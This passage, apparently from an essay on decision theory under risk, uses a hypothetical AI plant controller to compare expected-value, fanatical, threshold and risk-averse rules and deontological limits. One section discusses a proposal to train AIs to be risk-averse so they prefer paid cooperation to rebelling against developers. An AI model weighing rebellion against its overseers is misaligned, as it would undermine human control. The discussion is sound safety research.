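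The equality also means that an outcome can become less likely and still count for more. Suppose the engineers add further disasters to option A, each ten times less likely than the one before and twenty times worse. The running total includes the 0.25 expected deaths among the workers:

| Chance of the outcome | Deaths | Expected deaths added | Running total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 200 | 1 | 1.25 |
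| 1 in 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 3.25 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 80,000 | 4 | 7.25 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1.6 million | 8 | 15.25 |
| 1 in 2 million | 32 million | 16 | 31.25 |
| 1 in 20 million | 640 million | 32 | 63.25 |

The second row is enough to make acting now worse than waiting. Each new row accounts for more than half of the total expected harm at that point, so the result depends mostly on the outcome the engineers know least about. All the added rows together have a probability of only about 1 in 1,800. If each disaster were five times worse than the last instead of twenty, each row would add half as much expected harm as the one above it, and the least likely outcomes would soon add too little to matter.

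### The dispute over fanaticism

If there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, a large enough disaster can outweigh any certain harm, however small the disaster's probability, as long as it is above zero. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, states it for harms as well as benefits: for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

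Wilkinson illustrates the version for benefits with a donor who has $2,000. The donor can spend it on bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on speculative physics, which has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Maximising expected value favours the physics even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and the same is true for a finite number of lives if the number is large enough. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd, but distrusts it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People who reason like that would ignore the release at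 the plant, which is half as likely as that harm.

The case for fanaticism does not depend on expected value. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

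Beckstead and Thomas find all three possible responses unpalatable. A theory is *reckless* if it implies that the whole series of swaps is worth making. It is *timid* if it implies that some swap is not worth making because of a tiny loss of probability, however much larger the prize. The third option is to deny transitivity. The same problem arises for harms, where timidity looks even worse. If harm has an upper limit and ten million deaths are close to it, a billion deaths count as hardly any worse. A planner might then accept a real chance of a billion deaths instead of ten million in return for a trivial benefit.

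Wilkinson adds a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism. Suppose a chance is so tiny that no number of deaths at that chance is worse than five certain deaths. Now replace the five deaths with a much milder harm, such as one broken arm. If a big enough disaster at the tiny chance is worse than the broken arm, then multiplying both harms by the same large number will reverse the ranking, even though the chances stay the same. If no disaster at the tiny chance is worse than the broken arm, then somewhere between that chance and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities where a trivial harm at the higher one is at least as bad as any catastrophe at the lower one.

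His other main objection is that a ranking should not depend on events that the decision cannot affect, such as how many people suffered in ancient Egypt. This objection applies to the plant. The square-root scale ranked option A first, but if the engineers add 1,000 deaths from past industrial accidents to every outcome, it ranks C first and A second. Nobody at the plant can change those deaths, and it is hard to see why they should affect the decision. The engineers could count only the deaths that follow from the present choice, though Beckstead and Thomas note objections to judging options by the difference one makes.

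Two requirements give a fairly strong argument for counting deaths one for one: the ranking of options must stay the same when every number of deaths is multiplied by a constant, and when a constant is added to every number. Among smooth scales that satisfy the axioms, only powers, such as the square root or the square, meet the first requirement, and only exponential and linear scales meet the second, so only the linear scale meets both. Someone who thinks that 200 deaths together are a different kind of event from 200 separate deaths will probably reject the first requirement, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them.

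### Replies from the other side

Fanaticism also has problems. In a version of the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands tails. The prize is 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each additional toss. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. The gamble is therefore better than any prize it can produce. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory ranks some gambles above all their possible prizes in this way, unless it rejects the very plausible principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

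Tarsney shows how such a gamble can lead someone into a bad series of choices. Whatever prize she wins, she will prefer to exchange it for a new ticket. Because she foresees this, she will choose a gamble that gives a slightly smaller prize in every case but allows no exchange. She is then certain to end up worse off than if she had taken the better gamble and kept the prize.

Tarsney does not conclude that rationality forbids giving great weight to small probabilities. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), he argued that the intuitions against fanaticism cannot be satisfied in full generality, and the 2026 book defends a middle position on which rational people may differ, within limits, over extreme risks. Barrett is more confident that common sense can be defended. *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible moderate views,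 and that others raise problems fanatics face too.

Other recent work tries to repair expected value itself. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the expected value of humanity's whole future may be undefined. His model is the Pasadena game, in which gains and losses alternate and the expected value is the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... Adding the terms in a different order can produce any total. If the future resembles this game, expected value alone cannot rank any two options, but he describes a stronger theory that may be able to. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes a way to give different infinite values to gambles that would otherwise all be valued as simply infinite. This requires abandoning the continuity axiom or restating it with infinitesimal probabilities.

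### Ignoring very small probabilities

A more practical response is to ignore the least likely outcomes. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter. The naturalist Buffon later proposed a fixed cut-off of 1 in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Monton defends a modern version.

Nicholas Smith's argument for ignoring very small chances, as Wilkinson reports it, is that nobody can calculate with perfect precision, so any workable rule must allow a small margin of error. That includes the rule that one may ignore outcomes with no chance of happening, so one may also ignore outcomes whose chance is within the margin. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need a margin of error too, which would raise the cut-off again, and so on until one could ignore everything. The version that Smith himself seems to favour has no fixed cut-off.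 When a gamble has finitely many outcomes, the cut-off can be set below the chance of the least likely one, so at the plant it would not exclude any outcome.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for rounding down, which is that evidence is usually too coarse to support a definite probability for a very unlikely event. That fairly describes the evidence about the release. But if the engineers can't distinguish 1 in 10,000 from zero, they can't distinguish it from 1 in 5,000 either, so the evidence gives them no reason to round down rather than up.

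The choice of cut-off can also change which option is best. A cut-off of 1% excludes the release, so A's expected deaths fall to 0.25, against 0.75 for C. The controller would then act without sounding the siren, because the siren only protects people from the release, which no longer counts. With a cut-off of 0.4%, C is best again, and no fact about the plant favours one cut-off over the other.

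Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also argues that anyone who ignores improbable states will act differently depending on how they describe the world. Suppose the cut-off is 0.1%. A release with a 0.5% chance counts, but if the engineers list it as eight equally likely releases, one for each wind direction, each has a chance of about 0.06% and all eight are ignored. Barrington also points out that differences below the cut-off stop mattering. An engineer would have no reason to reduce a risk from 0.09% to 0.001%, or, when two releases are both below it, to prefer one that kills 20 people to one that kills 200.

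Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that solves the problem of division. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and gives only tie-breaking weight to those at either extreme whose combined probability is below the cut-off. Splitting the release by wind direction then makes no difference, because all eight outcomes are at the same extreme. The jump at the cut-off remains, so one death with a probability just above it could outweigh 200 deaths with a probability just below it. Beckstead and Thomas do not think the harm version of this view is tenable.

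Finally, small risks add up. If a thousand plants each have one fire, and each controller ignores a 1 in 2,000 chance of a release, there is a 39% chance of at least one release. A chain of decisions can even make a disaster certain. For example, a planner might face 1,000 equally likely scenarios and disregard any change confined to scenarios with a combined chance below 1 in 500. The planner accepts a measure that saves one life in every scenario but kills 2,000 people in one of them, then accepts a similar measure for each of the other 999 scenarios. Together, the measures save 1,000 people and kill 2,000 in every scenario. This is a numerical version of an argument in Tarsney's book, which shows that a general refusal to give weight to small changes in probability leads to circular preferences.

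### When the number of deaths has a ceiling

Most of the paradoxes arise only when the stakes can grow without limit, and the stakes at a chemical plant are limited. Suppose the gas could reach at most 4,000 people, even in the worst wind. The sum for each option is then finite, so nothing like the St Petersburg or Pasadena game can occur. A disaster with a probability below 1 in 800 can never outweigh five certain deaths, because its expected toll is less than 4,000 ÷ 800, or 5.

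The devil's bargains also can't continue indefinitely. Suppose each step multiplies the number of deaths by ten and reduces their probability by 0.1%. Starting from five certain deaths, nine steps give a 99.1% chance of five billion deaths. A tenth step would require more people than are alive. Someone can therefore rank each step as worse than the last without having to fear a negligible chance.

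A ceiling on deaths also gives the engineers a better way to decide which outcomes to leave out. Acting now leads to 0.75 fewer expected deaths than waiting. Outcomes missing from the table could add at most 4,000 deaths multiplied by their combined probability, so they cannot reverse the result if that probability is below about 1 in 5,300. Unlike Buffon's cut-off, this limit depends on how many deaths are at stake. It also applies to the combined probability, so it still holds when an outcome is split into several less likely ones or when many small risks add up. If the gas could reach 80,000 people, the limit would be about 1 in 107,000.

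The objections to a fixed cut-off still apply in full, since they hold even for ordinary numbers of deaths. The lesson of the table's second row also still applies. A 1 in 2,000 chance of 4,000 deaths is within the ceiling and would be enough to make waiting better than acting now. The engineers would need good grounds for excluding that possibility, and their 2% doubt about the model is about a hundred times the limit of 1 in 5,300.

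The ceiling depends on counting only deaths caused by this fire or this release. If harm includes every later effect on future generations, Wilkinson's worry about undefined totals applies to the plant too. Some emergencies have no comparable ceiling even on the narrower count. At a laboratory that stores a contagious pathogen, an escape could reach most of the world's population, and the lower rows of the table would be much harder to dismiss.

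## Giving rare catastrophes extra weight

Someone who thinks that a 1 in 200 chance of killing 200 people is worse than one certain death still has to decide how much worse. There are several risk-averse rules, and the table compares four of them with expected deaths. Lower numbers are better, but only numbers in the same row can be compared.

| Rule | A: act now | B: wait | C: warn, then act | B beats A when |
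|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0.85 | never, on these figures |
| Average of deaths squared | 201 | 10 | 5.75 | the exponent is above about 1.15 |
| Average of the worst 5% of cases | 24.5 | 5 | 6.5 | the share counted is below 25% |
| Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² | 2.48 | 3.20 | 1.58 | the power is above about 3.3 |
| Worst case | 200 | 5 | 20 | always, on these figures |

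Option C is best or second best in every row, which is another reason to fit a siren. Choosing between A and B when the siren is broken is harder.

### Raising the number of deaths to a power

The simplest change is to raise the number of deaths in each outcome, d, to a power k before averaging:

H(a) = Σ p(oᵢ | a) · dᵢᵏ.

When k is 1, the sum is the expected number of deaths. As k increases, large accidents count for more. The sum is 0.05 × 5ᵏ + 0.005 × 200ᵏ for acting now and 0.4 × 5ᵏ for waiting. The two are equal when 40ᵏ = 70, which gives k ≈ 1.15. Option C has a lower sum than waiting as long as k is below about 2.8.

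The break-even exponent of 1.15 is easier to judge when converted into a weight for each death. An accident that kills d people has a weight of dᵏ, or dᵏ⁻¹ for each person killed. At the break-even exponent, a resident who dies in the release counts 1.75 times as much as a worker who dies in the fire. With squaring, the resident counts 40 times as much. Many people might accept the first ratio, perhaps because losing much of a neighbourhood is a harm beyond the individual deaths. The second is much harder to reconcile with the idea that everybody's life matters equally.

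Even so, some safety regulators have in effect used squares. They plot a *frequency-number curve*, which shows, for each number N, how often per year a site is expected to have an accident that kills N or more people. A regulator can then draw a line that the curve should stay below. For many years the Dutch criterion for the group risk around hazardous plants was

F(N) ≤ 10⁻³ / N² per year, for N of 10 or more.

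An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times rarer. Accidents with 10 or more deaths could be expected at most once in 100,000 years, and those with 100 or more at most once in ten million. The Dutch authorities treated the line as a guide value, so they could approve a plant above it if they gave reasons.

For 200 deaths, the line is at one accident in 40 million years. If acting now causes a release once in every 200 fires, the plant could stay below the line only if it had such a fire less than once in 200,000 years. Option A looks reckless by this criterion, which was designed for licensing plants and planning the land around them and doesn't count the people a action might rescue. Because the criterion starts at ten deaths, waiting could never exceed it, no matter how many fires there were or how many workers died in them. A controller needs a rule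 that counts the harm from both acting and waiting.

### Averaging only the worst outcomes

Another approach is to ignore the better outcomes altogether. *Conditional value at risk* is the average harm in the worst share q of cases:

CVaR(a) = (1/q) · Σ qᵢ · dᵢ,

where the sum starts with the worst outcome and includes just enough probability, qᵢ, from each one to make a total of q.

Suppose the engineers average the deaths over the worst 5% of cases. If the controller acts now, the release accounts for 0.5 percentage points of that 5%, and cases in which the five workers die account for the other 4.5. The average is (0.005 × 200 + 0.045 × 5) / 0.05 = 24.5 deaths. If the controller waits, the five workers die in all of the worst 5% of cases, so the average is 5. Counting a larger share of cases lowers the average for acting now, because it includes more cases in which nobody dies. The two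 averages are equal when the share is 25%. Finance uses this measure widely, commonly with a share of 5% or 1%, and at either share the controller should wait.

Conditional value at risk differs from plain *value at risk*, which is the level of harm that an option exceeds with a probability of at most q. At 5%, the value at risk is five deaths for both options, because the chance of a release is too small to affect it. It would still be five if the release killed 200,000 people. Conditional value at risk was a response to this weakness, and it does depend on the size of the disaster.

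This measure's own weakness is that it ignores every outcome outside the share counted. With the share set at 5%, waiting scores 5 whether the workers have a 40% chance of dying or are certain to die. The controller would therefore leave five people to certain death rather than act with a 94.5% chance that nobody dies. An engineer could reduce this problem by giving the measure a weight and adding it to expected deaths, but would then have to defend both the share and the weight.

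### Buchak's theory

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak puts the aversion to risk somewhere else. Two people may agree about how bad each outcome is and how likely it is, yet differ in how much they care about securing a decent minimum as opposed to keeping a better result possible. In her *risk-weighted expected utility*, we list the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ. We start with the worst and add each improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well:

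REU = u₁ + Σ r(pᵢ*) · (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), for i from 2 to n.

Here pᵢ* is the chance of getting outcome i or something better. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%, so the person is risk-averse.

With each death counted as −1, the two options at the plant come to

- A: −200 + 0.995² × 195 + 0.945² × 5 = −2.48
- B: −5 + 0.6² × 5 = −3.20.

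Acting now still wins by almost the same margin as before, because waiting also risks people's lives. Squaring turns the 0.5% chance of a release into a weight of about 1%, and the 40% chance that the workers die while waiting into a weight of 64%. Each option gets worse by about 1.2 deaths. On this theory, a moderately cautious machine would act now, although people often assume that a cautious machine would wait.

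Waiting comes out better only if r raises probabilities to a power above about 3.3. Someone that cautious who valued every dollar equally would pay only about $10 for a 50% chance of $100. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews the evidence on how people choose. In one well-known set of experiments with monetary gambles, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse. Across studies, people commonly give up 20% to 50% of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk. For a 50% chance of a prize, that corresponds to a power between about 1.3 and 2, well below 3.3.

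This comparison is limited because the evidence concerns money and mostly moderate odds. Also, r does not have to be a power. Someone who agrees with squaring, except for treating the 0.5% chance of a release as if it were 1.4%, would narrowly prefer waiting. Quite possibly, many people feel that way about small chances of disaster.

Buchak's theory violates the independence axiom behind expected utility. Its defenders regard this as an advantage, because many people's choices violate the axiom too. Maurice Allais devised the standard example. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of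 $5 million in the second. Expected utility theory can't allow both preferences, whatever utilities the three amounts have, because both choices come down to whether to swap an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Buchak's theory allows both. If r(p) = p³ and utility equals the amount in millions of dollars, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.97, while in the second choice the chance of $5 million is worth nearly four times as much as the chance of $1 million.

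People still disagree about whether this shows that the axiom is wrong or that most people are irrational. In practice, an engineer would have difficulty choosing r, because it could have many shapes and nothing about the plant determines which one is right.

### Judging by the worst case

Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so by this rule the controller should again wait. It is the extreme version of the other three rules, each of which gives the same result once the exponent on deaths is high enough, the share of cases is small enough, or the power in Buchak's function is large enough.

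The worst-case rule's verdict depends heavily on which outcomes the engineers list. Suppose an engineer adds a one in a million chance that, if the controller waits, the fire will spread to a neighbouring tank farm and kill 300 people. The rule now favours acting, although the expected deaths from waiting have risen by only 0.0003. John Rawls gave the most famous defence of worst-case reasoning, but he was discussing people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it or how likely each position was. The engineers have a fairly good estimate of the risk from waiting and a rough one of the risk from the release, and they have no reason to ignore either.

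### Two objections to penalising large accidents

In 1984 Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued, in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, that no function of the number of deaths is a good guide to how seriously society should take an accident, because much of its impact depends on what people think it reveals about the future. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but it had enormous consequences for the nuclear industry because it suggested that worse accidents were possible. A coach crash that kills dozens of people may change very little if people already understand the danger. Slovic and colleagues recommended modelling an accident's consequences instead of raising the number of deaths to an exponent.

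Listing those consequences makes the claim easier to check than using an exponent to stand in for them, though an exponent is convenient because large accidents tend to have more such consequences. Option A and waiting are equally good if a release does as much harm as 350 deaths, so the engineers would have to find further harm equivalent to 150 deaths. This could include patients who die because the hospital is full, or people hurt when other plants shut down their own rescue systems after the news. The engineers might find that much harm, but they might also find that waiting has further consequences if workers elsewhere learn that the system let five of their colleagues burn when it could probably have saved them.

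Ralph Keeney raised a different problem in 1980. He proved that a preference for avoiding catastrophes conflicts with a preference for spreading risk equally, if society's ranking depends only on how many people die. Take two people whose deaths are independent events, and a total risk of 20 percentage points to divide between them:

| Division of the risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Average of deaths squared |
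|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for one person, none for the other | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 10% for each | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.22 |

Expected deaths are 0.2 in both cases. Sharing the risk equally is fairer, but it creates a small chance that both people die. Anyone who squares the number of deaths, or raises it to any other power above 1, must therefore prefer to put the whole risk on one person. Preferring the equal division under this method requires an exponent below 1, which treats two deaths together as less than twice as bad as one.

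This conflict arises at the plant, although the deaths there are not independent. Waiting concentrates the risk on five people, while acting now lowers their risk but exposes 200 others to a small one. Someone who wants equal risks therefore has some reason to favour A, but fear of catastrophe is a reason to favour B.

There are two good replies to Keeney. First, his result depends on judging everything by the number of dead. If fairness matters, we can add a separate term for how unequal people's chances are and still give extra weight to large accidents. Second, we can sometimes equalise risks without linking them. If a coin toss decides which of the two people faces the 20% risk, each has a 10% chance of dying and they can't both die. The two aims can therefore be combined, but the engineers would have to choose a second weight, and no coin toss would remove the conflict at the plant.

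### Whose attitude to risk

Reasonable people would choose different exponents, so somebody's attitude to risk has to prevail. Thoma calls the question of whom a machine acts for the *moral proxy problem*. She argues that a machine may be risk-averse when it acts for an individual user but should be risk-neutral when it acts for designers or regulators.

In one of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.002 against 0.003, but Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. A designer who settles 100,000 such cases at once has almost no such reason for caution, because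 changing lanes leads to 200 expected deaths, against 300 for staying in lane, and has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

Sharing responsibility between designers and users does not avoid the choice, because the decision must be framed one way or the other before anyone can make it. If the machine follows individual attitudes, many copies of it will almost certainly do worse in total. Thoma also notes that luck partly determines which users' machines ever meet an emergency, so it seems unfair to hold only the unlucky users responsible. If the machine follows the designer, it will sometimes make a choice that its user would have rejected even after careful thought, and the user may have to live with the memory of it. Following the designer would also give companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. In a short article for the London School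 of Economics, Thoma adds that the right answer may depend on the context.

The case for a risk-neutral designer depends on results averaging out over many emergencies, which happens slowly at the plant. The chance that always acting kills more people than always waiting is about one in three over 100 fires and still about 6% over 1,000. In the lane-changing case, the worst outcome is only twice as bad as the alternative, whereas a release is 40 times as bad as losing the five workers.

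Mistakes that every copy shares are a more serious problem because they don't even out over many fires. If the true chance of a release is 1% instead of 0.5%, acting leads to 2.25 expected deaths per fire, compared with 2.00 for waiting. The chance that always acting kills more people than always waiting is then about 64% over 1,000 fires and about 89% over 10,000.

The engineers' 2% doubt about their model is an even clearer example. If the model is right, always acting saves about 750 lives over 1,000 fires. If it is wrong in the way they fear, and one fire in five causes a release, always acting loses about 38,000 lives. A designer who installs the program everywhere takes this gamble only once, with a 98% chance of the first result and a 2% chance of the second, so the results can't average out over time. The manufacturer would withdraw the program after the first few releases, so the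 toll should be much lower than 38,000. But if the chance of a release were 1% instead of the 0.5% the engineers expected, the error could go unnoticed for a very long time.

So Thoma's argument supports risk neutrality about the part of the danger that varies independently from fire to fire. It doesn't support neutrality about errors that all the copies share, where the designer is in much the same position as an individual who chooses once.

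### Proxies, tools and people who are neither

In a report for Rethink Priorities, funded by an OpenAI grant, Clatterbuck and colleagues ask a similar question about AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex actions with little supervision. They describe two models. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* exists to produce good results, so its developers should set its attitude to risk or keep it within narrow limits. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name is more like a proxy, so it represents that person badly if it takes chances they never would.

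The choice between these models depends partly on why people care about risk. A financial adviser might secretly stake a cautious client's retirement savings on an extreme bet and win. If her caution is only a strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing she values, but if she also cares about not having her savings gambled with, she has lost something even though she is richer. The second view favours copying the user's attitude to risk, though within limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues deny that a self-driving car should adopt the preferences of a user who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

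The controller at the plant fits the tool model better, because it represents nobody. Treating it as a proxy for everyone affected would not help, because each worker and resident faces only two outcomes, living or dying. If they care only about their own survival, they will prefer the option that gives them the lower chance of dying, whatever their attitude to risk. Every worker then prefers A and every resident prefers B. Attitudes to risk matter only when somebody adds up the deaths of different people.

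This also limits a principle of Buchak's that both Thoma and Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss. Under this principle, when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. The principle is attractive for a doctor with an unconscious patient. At the plant, the engineers would have to apply it to the total number of deaths, and whether they should act would depend on whether a power above 3.3 is still reasonable. If the ordinary range ends at about 2, they should act even under this cautious principle.

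### Making AI agents risk-averse

Several recent projects try to give AI systems a particular attitude to risk, most of them for other purposes. Developers usually train a language model to earn the highest average reward. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) instead optimises a measure of risk to make very bad outputs rarer, and reports that its models also did better than conventionally trained ones over all prompts. The tests used small, old models on tasks such as continuing film reviews without turning hostile. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a single language model whose level of caution users can adjust without retraining it. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) applies value at risk and conditional value at risk to systems that divide a task among several AI agents, and searches for the combination whose worst outcomes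 do the least harm. Its tests were control tasks similar to video games. These methods would have the weaknesses described above, including the difficulty of deciding how large a share of cases to count.

A more ambitious proposal concerns AI systems that might turn against their developers. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest training AIs to be risk-averse about the resources they control, such as money and computing power. They recommend *constant absolute risk aversion*, in which wealth w has the utility

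u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α sets the degree of aversion. With α at 0.01 per dollar, an AI gains very little from wealth beyond a few hundred dollars. Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it vast resources, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. It would choose cooperation for a promised payment of about $394. A risk-neutral AI would want nearly all the resources that a successful rebellion could bring.

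Offering payment won't dissuade an AI that is nearly certain a rebellion would succeed, and an AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with near certainty than earn a larger sum with a moderate chance. Forethought also acknowledges that the training could change the AI's wider character in unexpected ways.

This proposal concerns the AI's own resources, so it would not make the controller at the plant any more careful with the residents. An AI that is extremely cautious about its own wages could still rank rescues by expected deaths. Thornley and MacAskill point out that its employers could still pay it to make risk-neutral decisions with other people's money, as hedge funds do with cautious traders.

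Applying the same curve to deaths would set the harm of d deaths at e^(αd) − 1. Unlike a power function, this avoids Wilkinson's objection about ancient Egypt, because past deaths don't affect the ranking. Waiting beats acting now if α is above about 0.0053 per death. At that value, a death counts twice as much as the first when about 130 people have already died in the same accident. As with the exponent of 1.15, a fairly mild preference against large accidents is enough to favor waiting.

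It is doubtful that training can produce such a precise attitude. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, with α set at 0.01 per dollar, and trained four language models to behave as if those descriptions were always in their prompts. The models became much more risk-averse about money, although the method worked better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models. In the Gemma models, the attitude carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to lives saved. One trained model was too cautious on every question where the options were nearly equal. The training also unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for short-term rewards.

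These results don't apply well to the plant, where the decision depends on the degree of caution. An exponent of 1.1 favours acting, while 1.2 favours waiting. A model that has learned to be careful, but not how careful, could choose either, and its developers would probably not know which until they tested it on cases very close to the real one.

Models also have attitudes to risk that nobody deliberately gave them. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 treated it as worth about 9.5, the score of a perfectly risk-neutral chooser on that test. This is probably because newer models calculate the average payoff. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more risk-averse, and its answers depended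 more on the setting.

The models' attitudes to risk also changed with the stakes and the beneficiary. When the average value of a monetary gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to giving up about 8% of that value for certainty, and Opus 5 went from about 5% to 15%. Five of nine models were more cautious with tokens for a human than with tokens for themselves. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 gave up the most for certainty, about a fifth of the average value, which is at the low end of the human range.

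In some of the realistic scenarios, a bad result triggered a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that some models then treated the threshold as a limit they must never cross and gave the same answer however the question was phrased. If a model treated a toxic release in the same way, it would in effect be following maximin. The experiments cannot show whether it would, because every gamble had even odds. A developer who wanted to use such a model at the plant would need to test it on scenarios with chances as small as 1 in 200, and with lives at stake instead of tokens.

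## Duties not to harm when the harm is only possible

Every rule compared so far treats a resident killed by the gas and a worker killed by the fire as the same kind of loss. A rule that penalises large accidents gives residents extra weight only because so many of them would die together. Many people think a resident's death should count for more even if only one resident died, because the controller would have killed that person, whereas it would have failed to save the worker. This view is common among *deontologists*, who believe that an act can be wrong even when it leads to the best outcome. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* includes among typical deontological commitments the view that duties not to harm people are more demanding than duties to help them.

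### Killing, side effects and consent

One ground for this view is the distinction between doing and allowing harm. At the plant, there is a toxic cloud only if the controller acts, so if it kills residents, the controller has done the harm. Suppose instead that a cloud is already drifting towards the streets, and the controller has enough power to stop the cloud or free the workers, but not both. The residents are still bystanders, but if they die, the controller has only allowed it, so on this ground their deaths count no more than the workers' deaths.

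Lazar thinks ignorance also affects the two duties differently. A phone call from you could save somebody who will otherwise die in the next five minutes, but you have no duty to rescue them because you cannot know whom to call. But if you kill someone in an accident you could not have foreseen, he thinks you have breached a duty to them, though you may be fully excused. On this view, even a release that no engineer could have predicted would wrong the residents.

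A different ground is the distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) discusses a standard case in which a pilot bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, this is worse than bombing a military target while knowing that some civilians nearby will die. A release at the plant would be a side effect, because option A does not depend on it to succeed, so a ban on intended killing does not cover option A. The doctrine still requires the expected good to be large enough to justify the side effect, so the engineers have to compare the two.

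A death can be unacceptable even when it is a side effect. Alongside the trolley case, Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a certain gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death would not help save the five, yet Foot thought the hospital must not make the gas. The hospital case is closer to the plant than the trolley case is, because the rescue creates a new danger instead of redirecting an existing one.

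The residents' lack of consent is a further ground for objecting to the risk. Acting now greatly improves the workers' chances, so it is reasonable to presume that they would agree, even if nobody can ask them. We cannot presume the same of the residents, who would bear a new risk and get nothing in return. The company could have asked them before the fire, but a single refusal or a single visitor would mean that someone at risk had not agreed. If everyone had agreed, perhaps because the same controller protects their street from spreading fires, a release would still kill them, but much of the objection would disappear. Option C's siren gives people a chance to take shelter, but it does not provide consent, and a person too ill to move has not agreed to the risk.

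### How much more a bystander would have to count

These grounds can be combined into a single weight w, where killing one bystander is as bad as failing to save w workers. The totals become 0.25 + w for option A (act now), 2.0 for option B (wait) and 0.75 + 0.1w for option C (warn, then act). A is worse than B if w is above 1.75, while C is worse than B only if w is above 12.5.

Judgements about simpler cases suggest what w might be. Someone who would divert the trolley, killing one person to save five, gives that killing a weight of at most five, while someone who agrees with Foot about the hospital gives the killing there a weight of at least five. If the same weight applies when the killing is only possible, anyone who agrees with Foot has to reject A. Rejecting C takes a weight two and a half times higher, which the hospital case alone does not support.

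The result also depends on which deaths are weighted. The attempt itself might cause the 5% chance that the workers die, in which case the controller would have killed them too. If those deaths are weighted, A's break-even value falls to 1.6 and C's falls to about 4.3, because only the extra ten percentage points in C's figure come from the delay. The workers' presumed consent is a good reason to leave their deaths unweighted. An error in the estimated chance of a release also has a large effect. The engineers' 2% doubt about their model lowers C's break-even value from 12.5 to about 7.

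### What a strict prohibition implies under risk

Many deontologists would object to putting a number on w at all. They think the duty not to kill limits what anyone may do, however many people a killing would save. Robert Nozick defended rights of roughly this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), but he saw that risk causes trouble for them, because it is unclear how small a probability of killing someone also violates that person's rights.

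Huemer considers three answers. The strictest is that any probability above zero is too high. This would forbid nearly everything, because almost any act might kill an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport. At the plant, the strictest answer would forbid waiting as well as acting, since the fire engine might hit a pedestrian on the way.

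The most lenient answer is that the prohibition applies only when the killing is certain, which means it would almost never apply. A machine could then take an action with a 99% chance of causing a release if enough workers were trapped.

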